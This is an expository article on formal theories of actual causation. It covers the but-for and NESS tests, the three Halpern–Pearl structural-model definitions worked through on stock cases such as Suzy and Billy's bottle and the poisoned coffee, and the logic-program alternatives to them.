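# Actual causation: the Halpern–Pearl definitions and the logic-program alternatives

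## The question, the stories and the two kinds of formal model

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and whatever brought it about on that occasion. A coroner who decides that poison killed the victim makes a claim of actual causation, as does an engineer who traces a crash to the brakes. Philosophers also call this token or singular causation and contrast it with type causation, the subject of general causal laws. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as a type claim, and the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for thirty years as an actual one. Neither kind of claim is enough to establish or refute the other. Smoking causes lung cancer even if David's tumour came from asbestos. Rain and drunkenness cause accidents in general, but faulty brakes may still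 have caused a particular accident on a wet night with a drunk driver.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, points out that general laws about how events depend on one another are enough to predict an outcome and to work out which interventions would change it. Actual causes matter afterwards, when people ask whose act was responsible, as courts routinely do. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, add that actual causes are also useful in artificial intelligence, because planning and diagnosis require explanations of why something happened, and these have to cite what actually caused it.

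The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions use structural equations, a formalism for computing what would have happened if something had been different. Other researchers start from logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules, and look for the cause in how the outcome came about. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose another definition because, they argue, no existing definition built on structural models handles all the standard hard cases. They attribute the difficulty to two ideas that do not always coincide: dependence, meaning that the effect would have changed had the cause been different, and production, meaning that influence passed from cause to effect through the steps in between.

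### The but-for test and its ancestry

The oldest formal proposal is the counterfactual definition, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for or *sine qua non* test. David Hume stated it in 1748, almost in passing, when he wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as a rewording of the quite different regularity definition, under which a cause is an object of a kind that is always followed by objects of the effect's kind. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, observe that the regularity definition makes the cause sufficient for the effect, while the counterfactual definition makes it necessary. Hume seems to have thought the two were equivalent, but they are not, and much of the later argument is about which one to repair.

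Hume did not develop the counterfactual version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), later empiricists avoided it because counterfactuals seemed obscure. David Lewis changed that in 1973. On his account, "if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred" is true when some possible world without *c* and without *e* is closer to the actual world than any world with *e* but without *c*. When both events occurred, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if this counterfactual is true. Lewis also ruled out what he called backtracking, which is reasoning that if *c* had been absent, its causes must have been absent too. Instead, one keeps the past as it was up to about the time of *c*. Without this rule, two effects of a common cause would count as causes of each other.

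### Three stories

A handful of very small stories has done most of the work in this literature. Three of them recur throughout.

**The forest fire.** An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree there, and the forest burns down. In the conjunctive version, the fire needs both the match and the lightning. In the disjunctive version, either alone would have been enough.

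**The bottle.** Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not.

**The poisoned coffee.** Assassin poisons Victim's coffee; Victim drinks it and dies. Backup is standing by and would have poisoned the coffee if Assassin had not. Victim would have lived if there had been no poison in the cup.

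The but-for test works for the conjunctive fire. The forest would not have burned if either the match or the lightning had been missing, so both count as causes, as nearly everyone would agree. In the disjunctive fire, neither passes the test, because the forest would still have burned if either one had been missing. This is overdetermination, in which each process is sufficient alone and each runs to completion. Lewis did not consider such cases a fair test of a theory, because they elicit no clear judgement. That defence does not cover the bottle, since almost everyone judges that Suzy's throw shattered it and Billy's did not. Her throw still fails the test, because the bottle would have shattered even if she had not thrown. Assassin's poisoning fails for the same reason, since Backup was waiting to act if Assassin did not.

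The bottle and the coffee are both cases of pre-emption, in which one process brings about the outcome and forestalls a backup. In the coffee story, Assassin's deed stops Backup from ever acting, whereas in the bottle story Billy does throw, but his rock arrives too late. This difference matters for Lewis's remedy, which defines causation as a chain of dependences, so that *c* causes *e* if *e* depends on some intermediate event which in turn depends on *c*. In the coffee story, the intermediate event is the presence of Assassin's poison in the cup. It depends on Assassin's deed, and the death depends on it because Backup has stood down by the time Victim drinks. No such event is apparent in the bottle story, because Billy's rock is in the air behind Suzy's the whole time hers is in flight, and it would break the bottle if hers were removed at any point.

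The legal scholar Wright drew a different lesson from cases like these in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), which put forward the NESS test. The test counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some set of conditions that actually obtained was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without it. The condition need not have been necessary for the outcome itself. The match, dry wood and oxygen together suffice for the disjunctive fire, but dry wood and oxygen alone do not, so the match is a cause, and so is the lightning by the same reasoning. Billy's throw is not a cause, because any sufficient set that needs it also requires the bottle to be intact when his rock arrives, and that condition never obtained. Wright and Puppe credit the idea, which is older than the acronym, to the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré.

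The test's result depends on what "sufficient" means. If an accurate throw is by itself sufficient for a broken bottle, Billy's throw passes after all. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern objects more generally that the test looks precise but does not define sufficiency, and he thinks that a definition needs the machinery of causal models. Wright answers that he means causal rather than logical sufficiency. A set of conditions is causally sufficient when it completes the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. Beckers (2020) argues in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Wright and Pearl both separate causal from logical sufficiency, and that Pearl reads a structural equation as a law with the same built-in direction as Wright's causal laws.

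### Structural causal models

A structural causal model *M* is a pair (*S*, *F*), where *S* is a signature and *F* is a set of equations. The signature is a triple (*U*, *V*, *R*), where *U* is the set of exogenous variables, *V* is the set of endogenous variables, and *R* gives the values each variable can take. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has exactly one equation in *F*, which gives its value as a function of the values of all the other variables. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables.

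Most of the literature covers only acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given a context, solving the equations in that order gives each variable exactly one value, so the model and context together determine everything that happens in the story.

The coffee story makes a convenient example. Let *A* be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, *B* be 1 if Backup does, and *D* be 1 if Victim dies, with 0 for the opposite in each case. Hitchcock writes the story with *A* simply given as 1. To match Halpern and Pearl's format one can add an exogenous variable *U* for whatever makes Assassin act:

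- *A* = *U*
- *B* = ¬*A* (Backup acts exactly if Assassin does not)
- *D* = *A* ∨ *B* (Victim dies if at least one of them acts)

In the context *U* = 1, the equations give *A* = 1, then *B* = 0, then *D* = 1, which matches the story.

An intervention models what would have happened otherwise by replacing a variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose Assassin had not poisoned the coffee. We replace *A* = *U* with *A* = 0 and keep *U* at 1. The second equation then gives *B* = 1, and the third gives *D* = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. Victim still dies, so the death does not depend on Assassin's act and the but-for test fails. In the usual notation, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*A* ← 0] *D* = 1, which means that in model *M* and context *u*, setting *A* to 0 leaves *D* at 1.

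If we set *A* to 0 and also hold *B* at 0, its value in the actual story, then *D* = 0. So with Backup's inaction held fixed, whether Victim dies does depend on what Assassin does. The Halpern–Pearl definitions all use this kind of dependence under a contingency, but they differ in which contingencies they allow.

Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language, since the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, uses a minimal example in which Suzy throws (*ST* = 1) and the window breaks if and only if she does (*WB* = *ST*). The biconditional is symmetrical in logic, but the structural equation runs only from the throw to the window, so an intervention that keeps the window whole leaves Suzy's throw unchanged. Likewise, in the coffee example, if some outside force saves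 Victim, one replaces the equation for *D* with *D* = 0 and finds that Assassin still poisoned the cup. Lewis's ban on backtracking therefore follows from the definition of an intervention.

In the forest-fire story, *L* stands for the lightning, *MD* for the dropped match and *FF* for the forest fire. The only equation of interest is *FF* = *L* ∧ *MD* in the conjunctive version and *FF* = *L* ∨ *MD* in the disjunctive version. Preventing the lightning reduces the disjunctive equation to *FF* = *MD*.

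The obvious model of the bottle has the same shape. With *ST* for Suzy's throw, *BT* for Billy's and *BS* for the shattering, it is *BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT*, which is the disjunctive fire with the names changed. Suzy and Billy play interchangeable parts in it, so no definition that looks only at the equations and the values could pick her out. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, *SH* for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and *BH* for Billy's rock hitting it:

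- *SH* = *ST*
- *BH* = *BT* ∧ ¬*SH*
- *BS* = *SH* ∨ *BH*

When both children throw, *SH* is 1, *BH* is 0 and *BS* is 1. The model is now asymmetric, because the equation for *BH* lets Billy's rock hit only if Suzy's has not. Suzy's throw still fails the but-for test, since setting *ST* to 0 makes *BH* 1 and *BS* stays 1, but a better definition could use the asymmetry to distinguish her throw from Billy's.

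A verdict about causes is therefore always relative to a model, and two reasonable modellers may reach different verdicts. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a virtue because it moves the dispute to which model describes the situation better, which they say is what people argue about in court anyway. Hitchcock is less optimistic and calls the choice of an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science". The approach can also seem circular, since its equations are already causal. Halpern and Pearl reply that they did not set out to reduce causation to something else. They use general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to answer questions about one fire.

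Even a correct model leaves out something people rely on when they judge causes. Suppose Assassin poisons the coffee, there is no Backup, and a Bodyguard with an antidote in her pocket does nothing. The death depends on the poisoning and on Bodyguard's inaction in the same way, yet the two seem different. Hitchcock explains the difference by distinguishing default from deviant values of a variable. The default is the value one would expect without any information about intervening causes, while a deviant value calls for an explanation. Acts that take bodily movement are usually deviant, and keeping still is usually the default. Which value is the default depends on the story rather than on physics. Being alive is the default for most people in most stories, but in a model of the raising of Lazarus the default is that he stays dead. By convention, 0 stands for the default and 1 for the deviant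 value, as in all the models above.

### Logic programs

A logic program consists of rules of the form "head if body", written with an arrow from right to left. A rule with an empty body is a fact. Fandinno, in *Deriving Conclusions From Non-Monotonic Cause-Effect Relations*, uses this one:

- *accident* ← *oil*
- *oil* ← *suzy*
- *suzy*

Suzy did something that spilled oil, and oil on the road leads to an accident. The symbols *accident*, *oil* and *suzy* are atoms, which are true only if some chain of rules derives them. The atom *suzy* is true because it is a fact, *oil* because the second rule applies to *suzy*, and *accident* because the first rule applies to *oil*. Without the fact *suzy*, nothing derives the other two atoms, so all three are false, whereas in ordinary logic the rules would leave open whether there was an accident. Rules may also contain "not", and "not *A*" holds when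 *A* cannot be derived. CP-logic, a causal language built on logic programming, adds a condition on when a process may rely on "not *A*".

The requirement of a derivation matters most when rules are circular. Read as the equations *p* = *q* and *q* = *p*, the rules *p* ← *q* and *q* ← *p* have two solutions, one with both atoms true and one with both false. Read as a logic program, they have only the solution with both false, because neither atom can be derived without the other. A logic program thus treats falsity much as Hitchcock treats defaults, since an atom needs support only to be true.

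The coffee story needs four rules:

- *death* ← *assassin*
- *death* ← *backup*
- *backup* ← not *assassin*
- *assassin*

The fact *assassin* blocks the third rule, so *backup* has no derivation, and the only derivation of *death* uses *assassin*. If we remove that fact, the third rule fires and *death* follows through *backup* instead, as in the equations. Unlike the but-for test, the program shows that Victim's actual death has a derivation from Assassin's act and none from anything Backup did.

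The difference comes from how the two formalisms represent the same laws. Beckers remarks that an equation such as *D* = *A* ∨ *B* packs two causal laws into one formula, "if *A* then *D*" and "if *B* then *D*". A logic program writes them as separate rules, so one can ask which of them fired. However, the existence of a derivation does not by itself define causation. Fandinno's example shows this when *oil* is added as a fact because somebody else had already spilled some. The accident now has two derivations, one that starts with Suzy and one that does not. Her act is no longer necessary for the accident, though her own chain of rules is intact. Whether she still counts as a cause depends on the conditions that a definition places on derivations.

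Using separate rules for the two throws does not solve the bottle problem either. A program with the rules *shattered* ← *suzy_throws* and *shattered* ← *billy_throws*, and with both throws as facts, has two derivations of the shattering that differ only in who throws. Nothing in the program represents that Suzy's rock arrived first, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

### What goes in

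Halpern and Pearl's definitions use only a model and a context, which together determine every actual value and every counterfactual. Anything that matters about the course of events, including who was first, must therefore be represented in the variables, the equations or the context.

Many accounts based on logic programs also take as input a record of how events unfolded. An example from Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), *CP-logic*, which introduced the language of that name, shows why. John always throws a rock at a window and breaks it with probability 0.6. Mary throws with probability 0.5, and if she does, she breaks it with probability 0.8. These laws require Mary's decision to throw to precede her hit, but they don't determine whether she throws before John. A probability tree lays out the possible histories step by step, so it must put either Mary or John first. Vennekens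 and colleagues draw one tree for each order, and the chance of a broken window is 0.76 in both. The order doesn't affect this prediction, but if both throws were on target, it matters for saying whose rock broke the window. A single branch of the tree supplies the order that the laws leave out.

Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023), in *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, turn this into an objection. They divide the input into a background theory, which holds general knowledge about things like rocks and bottles, and a scenario, which lists who did what and when. "Suzy's rock gets there first" belongs in the scenario, but they object that most existing definitions, both structural and logic-based, put it in the general part, as the equation for *BH* does. If the story changes so that Billy's rock arrives first, one has to rebuild the model instead of changing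 a single line of the scenario. They call this a failure of elaboration tolerance, the requirement that a small change to a story should need only a small change to its formal description.

The objection is weaker against structural models in general than it seems. Halpern had noted in 2015 that the context can determine who hits first, and that the modeller can also index the variables by time, with one variable for the bottle's state at each moment. He says neither change affects the verdict on Suzy and Billy. So structural models can represent the order of events, but only if the modeller includes it.

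## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test only because of Billy's. Without his throw, the bottle would break if she threw and stay whole if she did not. Halpern and Pearl therefore argue that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual circumstances, as long as it does under some suitable contingency. In their example, two fires advance on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. If firefighters had reached the house after fire A's arrival but before fire B's, the house would have burned with fire A and survived without it, a dependence that fire B hides in the actual circumstances.

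Testing for dependence under a contingency keeps the but-for test's attractive idea that a cause makes a difference, and it needs no counterfactuals beyond those a structural model already supplies. But it can count too many events as causes. The house's burning also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody started fire A, and the bottle's shattering depends on Billy's throw if Suzy doesn't throw. A definition must therefore restrict which contingencies are allowed. Halpern and Pearl's guiding idea is that a contingency must not interfere with the actual causal process. The definitions of 2001, 2005 and 2015 are successive attempts to make that idea precise.

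### The conditions common to all versions

A cause is a conjunction of facts, *X*₁ = *x*₁ ∧ … ∧ *X*ₖ = *x*ₖ, which the formulas below shorten to *X* = *x*. Often there is only one conjunct. The effect, φ, may be any combination of such facts using "and", "or" and "not". Only endogenous variables can appear in the cause or the effect. If a modeller leaves oxygen out of the forest-fire model, or puts it in the context, oxygen cannot count as a cause of the fire.

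*X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ in model *M* and context *u* if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the effect actually happened.
- **AC2.** φ depends on *X* = *x* under a permitted contingency. Each version of the definition has its own formula for this.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 contains nearly all of the definition's substance.

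### The original and updated versions of AC2

In the version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, one first divides the endogenous variables into two groups, *Z* and *W*, with *X* inside *Z*. Informally, *Z* contains the causal path from *X* to φ, and *W* contains whatever is off to the side. AC2 holds if, for some such division, there are alternative values *x*′ for *X* and values *w* for *W* that satisfy both of these conditions:

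- **AC2(a).** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
- **AC2(b).** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*] φ for every subset *Z*′ of *Z*, where *z* gives the actual values of the variables in *Z*′.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency *W* = *w*. The values in *w* need not be the actual ones, so one may suppose that Billy never threw. AC2(b) requires φ to hold when *X* is restored to its actual value under the same contingency, even if any of the variables on the path are also reset to their actual values. If φ fails, the contingency has disturbed the process that produced the effect.

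AC2(b) requires the effect to persist but lets the intermediate steps change. Halpern and Pearl illustrate the reason with a vote. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine counts the votes: *M* = *V*₁ + *V*₂, with *P* = 1 (the measure passes) if *M* is at least 1. To show that the first vote is a cause, we suppose that the second voter had voted against. The outcome then depends on the first vote, as AC2(a) requires. But the machine's total has dropped from 2 to 1, so if every variable on the path had to keep its actual value, neither vote would be a cause. Pearl's earlier "causal beam" definition had this problem and gave no cause for the measure's passing. AC2(b) requires only that the measure still pass, which it does whether the total is 1 or 2.

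The safeguard turned out to be too weak. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the counterexample, in which a prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and fires his own gun:

*D* = (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C*

In the actual situation, *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* does, so *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 1 and *D* = 1. *C* killed the prisoner, and *A* only loaded a gun that nobody fired. Yet *A* = 1 counts as a cause of *D* = 1 under the original definition. Let *W* contain *B* and *C*, and set *B* = 1 and *C* = 0. Then the prisoner dies if *A* loads the gun and lives if *A* does not, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) also holds, because *Z* contains only *A* and *D*, and resetting them to their actual values keeps *D* = 1.

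The trick lies in the imaginary shot by *B*, without which *A*'s loading would have done nothing. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl therefore required φ to survive when only part of the contingency is in force:

- **AC2(bᵘ).** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W*′ ← *w*, *Z*′ ← *z*] φ for every subset *W*′ of *W* and every subset *Z*′ of *Z*.

The "u" stands for "updated". In the loader story, AC2(bᵘ) fails because the prisoner lives when *A* = 1, *C* = 0 and *B* does not shoot, as he actually did not (*B* = 0). No other contingency makes *A* = 1 a cause, since the death depends on the loading only when *B* shoots and *C* does not.

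One can also keep the original definition and change the model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that an extra variable deals with the loader story, and that suitable extra variables can always deal with such cases. One that works here is *F*, for "*B* fires a loaded gun", with *F* = *A* ∧ *B* and *D* = *F* ∨ *C*. Under the contingency *B* = 1, *C* = 0, the old AC2(b) now allows one to reset *F* to its actual value of 0, and the prisoner lives even though *A* loaded. This is a reasonable way to model a shooting, but the modeller has to see that the simpler equation will give a bad answer before knowing to add the variable.

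### The modified version

Halpern and Pearl had noticed in 2001 that AC2(b) would be superfluous if contingencies could only "freeze" variables at their actual values. Setting *X* and *W* to the values they already have changes nothing, so φ is bound to hold. They rejected the restriction because of cases like the disjunctive fire, where the outcome depends on one match only if one supposes, contrary to fact, that there was no other source of fire. In 2015 Halpern adopted it after all:

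- **AC2(aᵐ).** There are a set *W* of endogenous variables outside *X* and alternative values *x*′ for *X* such that, if *w* gives the actual values of *W*, then (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.

In the modified definition, AC2 consists only of this clause and does not mention *Z*. It requires that the effect would not have occurred if the cause had been different and the variables in *W* had kept their actual values. If *W* is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

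Halpern bases his argument for freezing on how people defend causal claims. Someone who says that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle points out that her rock hit it and his did not. The modified test lets one hold these actual facts fixed, but it does not let one suppose that Billy never threw. The loader story then needs no special treatment, because *C* = 1 is a but-for cause of the death, while setting *A* to 0 does not prevent the death, whichever actual facts one freezes.

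An election example that Halpern takes from Jonathan Livengood shows how permissive the original and updated definitions are. One candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. Both definitions count the votes of the runner-up's two supporters as causes of the winner's victory. Suppose eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate instead, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the runner-up's supporters had also switched to the third candidate, the winner and the third candidate would have tied 9–9. That supporter's vote for the runner-up therefore counts as a cause of the victory. If the third candidate had not been standing, neither supporter's vote would have been a cause. The modified definition does not allow the eight hypothetical switches as a contingency, so neither vote is a cause, whether or not the third candidate stands.

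Freezing is also useful outside the stock puzzles. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, concede that it looks ad hoc at first and defend it with the example of a loan decision. In their example, gender affects the decision through salary and through how reliable the lender believes the applicant to be. Someone who thinks a lender may legitimately consider salary but not perceived reliability will want to separate the two effects. Holding perceived reliability at its actual value while changing gender isolates the effect that runs through salary. The modified definition applies the same operation to Suzy's throw.

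Halpern calls the triple (*W*, *w*, *x*′) that satisfies AC2 a *witness* to the fact that *X* = *x* is a cause. It specifies which variables are held fixed, at which values, and what alternative value *X* is given. He calls each conjunct of *X* = *x* *part* of a cause. The distinction between a cause and its parts hardly matters in the older definitions, but it often does in the modified one, because holding variables at their actual values can leave no single fact whose change would alter the outcome. In the disjunctive fire, for example, the cause is the conjunction of lightning and match, and each is only a part. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

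### The bottle, worked through

The naive model has one equation of interest, *BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT*, and both children throw. On the original and updated definitions, Suzy's throw is a cause, with the witness *BT* = 0 and *ST* set to 0, because if Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks exactly when Suzy throws. By the same argument, Billy's throw is also a cause. On the modified definition, neither throw is a cause by itself, because the other child's actual throw is enough to break the bottle. The bottle stays intact only if both throws change, so *ST* = 1 ∧ *BT* = 1 is the cause and each throw is part of it. All three definitions treat the children alike, which would be reasonable if the rocks had hit the bottle at the same time.

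Halpern and Pearl consider giving *BS* three values: 0 for an intact bottle, 1 for a bottle shattered by Suzy's rock and 2 for one shattered by Billy's. This gives the right verdict, but they admit that it "borders on cheating", because the modeller must identify the cause before writing down the model. They prefer the model with separate variables for the two hits, *SH* and *BH*, in which Billy's rock can hit only if Suzy's has not. The table shows what happens in each situation used in the tests.

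| Situation | *ST* | *BT* | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither child throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, with *BH* held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the updated definition, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking. Let *W* contain only *BT*, and set it to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, the bottle does not break, so AC2(a) holds. If she does throw, *SH* is 1 and the bottle breaks. It still breaks if Billy throws after all, or if *SH*, *BH* or *BS* is reset to its actual value, so AC2(bᵘ) holds as well.

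The test for Billy's throw is the mirror image, with *W* containing only *ST*, set to 0. AC2(a) holds, since the bottle survives if neither child throws. If Billy does throw, *BH* becomes 1 by its own equation and the bottle breaks. But AC2(bᵘ) also requires the bottle to break when *BH* is reset to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't, as the last row of the table shows. Billy's throw therefore fails AC2(bᵘ), and it would fail the original AC2(b) in the same way. The condition has to cover every subset of *Z* because otherwise Billy's throw would count as a cause.

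Halpern leaves the remaining choices of *W* to the reader. For the bottle to survive when Billy does not throw, the contingency has to keep Suzy's rock from hitting it or hold *BS* at 0. If it holds *BS* at 0, the bottle also survives when Billy does throw, so AC2(bᵘ) fails. If it prevents Suzy's hit, only *BH* can cause the bottle to shatter. If *BH* is in *Z*, one can reset it to 0. If *BH* is in *W*, the contingency must already set it to 0, because otherwise the bottle would shatter even without Billy's throw. In both cases the bottle survives when Billy throws, so AC2(bᵘ) fails again.

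The modified definition gives the same verdicts with a shorter argument. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if *BH* is held at its actual value of 0 and she does not throw, Billy still throws but his rock does not hit, and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because, if he does not throw, Suzy still throws and her rock breaks the bottle, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. The situation that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause is the last row of the table, the same row that ruled out Billy's throw under the updated definition.

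Halpern and Pearl draw a general lesson about pre-emption from this. To argue that one event was the cause and its rival was not, one needs a variable whose value would have been different if the rival had been the cause. Lawyers use such a variable when two people fired at a victim from different sides and the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables don't change the verdicts unless they create a new route from one event to another. Adding intermediate steps to the forest-fire model still leaves two routes to the fire, one from the lightning and one from the match. Adding *SH* and *BH* creates a new route from Suzy's throw to the bottle, which runs through her hit and then through Billy's failure to hit.

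One might object that *SH* and *BH* also smuggle in the answer. After all, it is the shattering of the bottle that stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact one, and the model makes Suzy's hit do so directly. Halpern and Pearl's reply is a model that describes the bottle moment by moment and does not mention whose rock is whose. A rock hits the bottle at a given moment if somebody throws at that moment and the bottle is not already broken, and a broken bottle stays broken. With Suzy's throw at the first moment and Billy's at the second, the equations are:

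- *H*₁ = *ST* and *BS*₁ = *H*₁
- *H*₂ = *BT* ∧ ¬*BS*₁ and *BS*₂ = *BS*₁ ∨ *H*₂

At a third moment nobody throws, so *BS*₃ = *BS*₂. Under the modified definition, if we hold *H*₂ fixed at 0, whether the bottle is broken at the end depends on Suzy's throw. Billy's throw fails both tests for the same reasons as before. To reach this verdict, the model therefore has to include the order of the throws, which is part of the story, but it doesn't need a variable for "Suzy's hit".

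The model also shows how far the definitions depart from Lewis's chains of dependence. Whether the bottle is broken at the second moment does not depend on whether it is broken at the first, because Billy's rock would have broken it by then. Suzy's throw can also cause an outcome without hastening or altering it. If Joe could not drink from that bottle on Tuesday night, her throw caused that, although he would have been just as unable to drink from it if only Billy had thrown.

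Suppose that a noise makes Suzy delay her throw slightly, though she still throws before Billy. The updated definition counts the noise as a cause of the bottle's ending up broken, which nobody would say it was. The noise passes the test because of the contingency in which Billy does not throw and the bottle stays intact at the first moment, whatever hits it. Without the noise, Suzy's rock hits the bottle at that moment and does not break it. With the noise, she throws a little later and the bottle breaks. Halpern and Pearl's final 2005 definition avoids this result by adding a list of allowable settings of the variables to the model and restricting AC2 to those settings. A modeller who thinks it absurd that a rock should hit the bottle and leave it whole can exclude that combination.

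The modified definition, which freezes only actual values, still has this difficulty. In the noisy story, the bottle was intact at the first moment and Billy's rock did not hit it. The definition therefore lets us freeze both facts, suppose that there was no noise, and arrive at the same unbreakable bottle. But these facts and the absence of noise together describe something that would hardly happen. Halpern's later work excludes such cases by ranking situations by how normal they are.

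### How the three definitions are related

Halpern proves that every but-for cause consisting of a single fact is a cause under all three definitions. The proof takes *W* to be empty, so AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) follow directly from the but-for dependence. AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) hold because setting *X* and any other variables to their actual values changes nothing.

A second theorem covers the harder cases, showing that if *X* = *x* is part of a cause on the modified definition, it is a cause on both the original and the updated one. Suppose the modified cause is a conjunction of several facts. To show that any one of them is a cause on the original definition, we move the others into *W*, at the values they take in the modified test, along with the facts that the test froze. Changing the chosen fact now makes the effect disappear, so AC2(a) holds. The safeguard would fail only if changing the others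 alone made the effect disappear, with the chosen fact at its actual value. But then the others would satisfy AC2(aᵐ) without it, and the original conjunction would violate AC3 because it would not be minimal. The same reasoning applies when one resets variables on the path or imposes only part of the contingency, so it covers the updated definition too.

In the disjunctive fire, for example, the cause on the modified definition is the lightning together with the match. Moving the match into *W* and setting it to 0 yields the witness that makes the lightning a cause on the older definitions. The theorem also implies that, in the bottle example, Billy's throw is not even part of a cause on the modified definition, because it is not a cause on the original one.

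The converse does not hold. In the 17–2–0 election, the runner-up's supporters are causes on the updated definition but are not part of any cause on the modified one. Eight of the winner's supporters could have overturned the result by switching to the runner-up, and fewer than eight could not have done so even if the runner-up's supporters had also changed their votes. AC3 therefore rules out any set that includes the runner-up's supporters.

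The theorem must be stated in terms of parts of causes because the definitions differ in the size of the causes they produce. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that a cause under the original definition is always a single fact. Halpern and Pearl thought in 2005 that this also held for the updated definition, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* showed that it does not. Under the modified definition, even the disjunctive fire has a cause made up of more than one fact. The modification simplifies the test, since finding a witness requires only choosing which facts to freeze and which alternative values to try, without further checks over subsets. Causation is also easier to compute under the modified definition.

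### The definition without structural equations

In a structural model, a cause has to be a conjunction of facts about variables, so one cannot ask whether a disjunction was a cause. Halpern and Pearl defended this exclusion in 2005 by arguing that, once all the facts are known, "*A* or *B* caused it" can only mean that *A* did or that *B* did. Structural models also provide no direct way to treat a belief or another counterfactual as a cause. In November 2025 Halpern and Pass removed these limits by stating the modified definition without equations. In their version, *A* is a cause of *B* if, conditional on some *C* that is actually true, *B* would not have happened but for *A*.

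The formal version takes a set of permitted conditions as an extra input. *A* is a cause of *B* in a state of the world *s* if:

- **AC1′.** *A* and *B* are both true in *s*.
- **AC2′.** Some permitted condition τ is true in *s*, and so is the counterfactual "if ¬*A* ∧ τ were true, ¬*B* would be true".
- **AC3′.** No permitted formula that is strictly weaker than *A* also satisfies AC2′.

This applies to any framework that has truth conditions for counterfactuals, including Lewis's account in terms of closest worlds. Halpern and Pass prove that, within structural models, it gives the same verdicts as the modified definition, provided that the permitted conditions are conjunctions of facts of the form *Y* = *y*.

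For Lewis-style models that match an acyclic structural model, they prove the same agreement, but only after permitting conditions of the form "*X* = *x* or *X* = *x*′". For "*X* had not been *x*", the modified definition lets one choose any alternative value *x*′ that makes the effect disappear, while Lewis's framework requires whichever alternative is closest to the actual world. The added condition restores the choice, because if *X* is not *x*, the condition forces it to be *x*′.

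Halpern and Pass have an example in which this matters. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he can defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. On the modified definition, his running away is a cause, since entering the right code instead would have prevented the explosion. Without the extra disjunctions, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. Running away was then a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't, which seems more sensible. But for a one-digit code, which he could have found by trying each digit, they think the modified definition gives the better answer. So neither set of permitted conditions is right for both cases.

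If every disjunction were permitted as a condition, any true statement *A* would count as making the difference to any other true statement *B*, however unrelated. TheAI-free proof uses the lone condition τ, "*A* or not *B*", which is true because *A* is. If *A* were false and τ still true, *B* would have to be false. Halpern and Pearl made much the same complaint in 2005 about the philosopher Stephen Yablo's proposal to hold features of the actual world fixed, which needs a further requirement that the features be natural. Permitting even the modest disjunction "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not", which is true, wrongly makes Billy's throw a cause of the shattering in the structural model. The verdicts therefore depend on which conditions are permitted, as they previously depended on which contingencies were, and Halpern and Pass say that they are still working out the effects of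 this choice.

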